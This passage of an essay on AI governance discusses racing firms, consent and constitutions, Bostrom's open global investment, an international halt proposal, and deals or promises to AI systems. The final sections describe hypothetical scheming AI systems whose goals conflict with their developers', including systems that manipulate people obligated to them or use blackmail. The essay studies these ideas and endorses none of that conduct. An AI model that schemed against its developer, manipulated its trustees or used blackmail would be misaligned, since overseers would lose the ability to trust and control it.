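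In the model's main examples, the sanctions are severe enough to cut an unsafe firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe firm. A $1 million fine would slow a large AI company far less. Han and colleagues suggest that firms could use ordinary contracts to enforce their commitments, but contracts between competitors might raise the antitrust problem. They also warn that, as the number of firms grows, the range of risks in which firms choose safety without regulation disappears.

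The model also leaves out everyone except the firms. At a 30% risk of disaster, two unsafe firms average 53.9 per round and two safe ones 51, so racing counts as the better outcome in the model. This is reasonable if a disaster ruins only the firm that took the risk. If a disaster could also kill people who live nearby, the firm's freedom to refuse a safety commitment puts their lives at risk. The model gives a good reason to combine voluntary commitments with real sanctions, but it can't show that a dangerous industry should be free to opt out.

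### Binding people who never agreed

A party that says it is binding itself may mostly be binding others, as in Sánchez-Cuenca's example of a religious government that closes the shops on Sundays. Political philosophers have discussed this problem as it applies to constitutions.

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that voters might hold elections only at fixed intervals to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. He later withdrew the suggestion, partly because constitutions may bind other people rather than those who make them (Rothwell, 2025, *Ulysses Rebound*). Thomas Jefferson had made a similar objection in 1789. He thought that the earth belonged to the living, and that enforcing a constitution on later generations was "an act of force, and not of right".

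One reply is that some rules make self-government possible. The political theorist Stephen Holmes compares constitutions to the rules of grammar, which restrict how people speak but also let them say things. Without rules about who may vote and how to count the votes, the living couldn't decide anything together. Rothwell objects that people disagree about what democracy requires. Someone who thinks it means majority rule may accept rules for counting votes but not a list of rights that a majority can't change.

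Others reply that a people is a single body that continues through time, so today's citizens are bound by their own earlier decision. Rothwell herself rejects the assumption behind the debate, that a real commitment has to be one's own choice, and argues that people are often committed by things outside their control. This may explain how someone can be committed to a constitution she inherited, but it doesn't explain what entitled its framers to write it for her.

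A developer that makes rules for a powerful technology has the same problem, and it can't claim to be one people with everyone its models affect. Holmes's reply can justify some of the developer's rules, such as letting outsiders inspect its models and making sure that people can still switch them off, because these rules leave others able to make their own decisions later. The reply doesn't justify a rule that permanently settles who will control the technology or profit from it.

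In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *open global investment*, in which ordinary companies would develop AI with general, human-like abilities, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Each company's host government would still regulate and tax it. Bostrom argues that this creates a kind of double veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and its host government.

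Critics object that the plan would make it seem legitimate for founders and early investors to gain extraordinary wealth and influence, even if they had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could tax the very largest incomes at higher rates. One suggestion from the discussion is for the biggest owners to sign a contract to give up some of their power, with the contract taking effect only if the others sign too.

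Someone who buys shares has accepted the investment. But a farmer with no savings, in a country without an AI company, can't buy shares, and neither the company nor its host government represents her. If the technology is as dangerous as many people fear, she still bears part of the risk. The law usually requires her agreement to impose a duty on her, but not to offer her a share. The risk she bears may be much worse than a legal duty, but it doesn't count as one.

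Asking everyone for consent isn't practical, since even Ruth could hardly have got a thousand villagers to agree about a path. Governments would have to consent on people's behalf, and the farmer's government would need some power over companies abroad.

Stopping AI development would also burden people who hadn't agreed to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They argue that a halt has to cover every country, because otherwise the next most advanced developer would carry on. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could use economic sanctions if that wasn't enough.

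A country that joins only to avoid sanctions hasn't agreed very freely. But if the danger is real, letting it refuse would put everyone else at risk without their consent. The consent rule can't settle this, because either way somebody bears a burden they didn't agree to.

### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want developers to make promises to the AI systems themselves. An AI system might have goals that conflict with its developer's but not be powerful enough to achieve them by force. The developer could offer to reward it later if it works safely and usefully now. But the system can't sue a developer that breaks its promise.

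Drawing on a discussion with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that the developer sign contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts. Each would publicly recommend that the system work for the developer. The developer would pay them if the system did this work safely and its plans for the money were acceptable. They would promise the system to spend the money as it asked. A court could enforce the contracts but not these promises, so the system would have to trust the people to keep them.

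A developer and one of these people could cancel their contract together, and the system couldn't stop them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* contains a related proposal for a foundation whose trustees would represent AI systems. A foundation might be harder to persuade than one person, but the system would still depend on the trustees.

In the discussion of Nardo's post, Mikhail Samin pointed out that the system can't easily check that the contracts exist, because the developer may be faking everything the system sees. Nardo agreed that this was a serious problem. A video call with someone the system trusts would be harder to fake than an email, but a system with that much access to the outside world is also harder to control. Stephen Fowler worried that an AI system could more easily manipulate people who felt obligated to it, and that such research might make blackmail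 more credible.

A further problem is that the developer may have trained the system to accept. If a company trains a model to say yes to every offer, the model's "yes" is not evidence that it agrees. Nardo suggests using whichever scheme AI systems find most convincing, but training could also affect what they find convincing.

Parents shape their children's preferences too, and we don't usually think this makes all their later agreements meaningless. A developer that trained a model to be generally helpful might be in a similar position. If it had rewarded the model for accepting this particular deal, its position would be much worse, because that resembles the manipulation that Darwall thinks prevents acceptance from counting.

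If Reinach is right that a promise only has to reach its addressee to be binding, it doesn't matter that the model's acceptance came from training. But the developer also controls what reaches the model, and it is debatable whether current models understand promises as his theory requires. A developer that had told a model it would pay $100 to a charity of the model's choice could still pay the money without first settling whether the model had really agreed.
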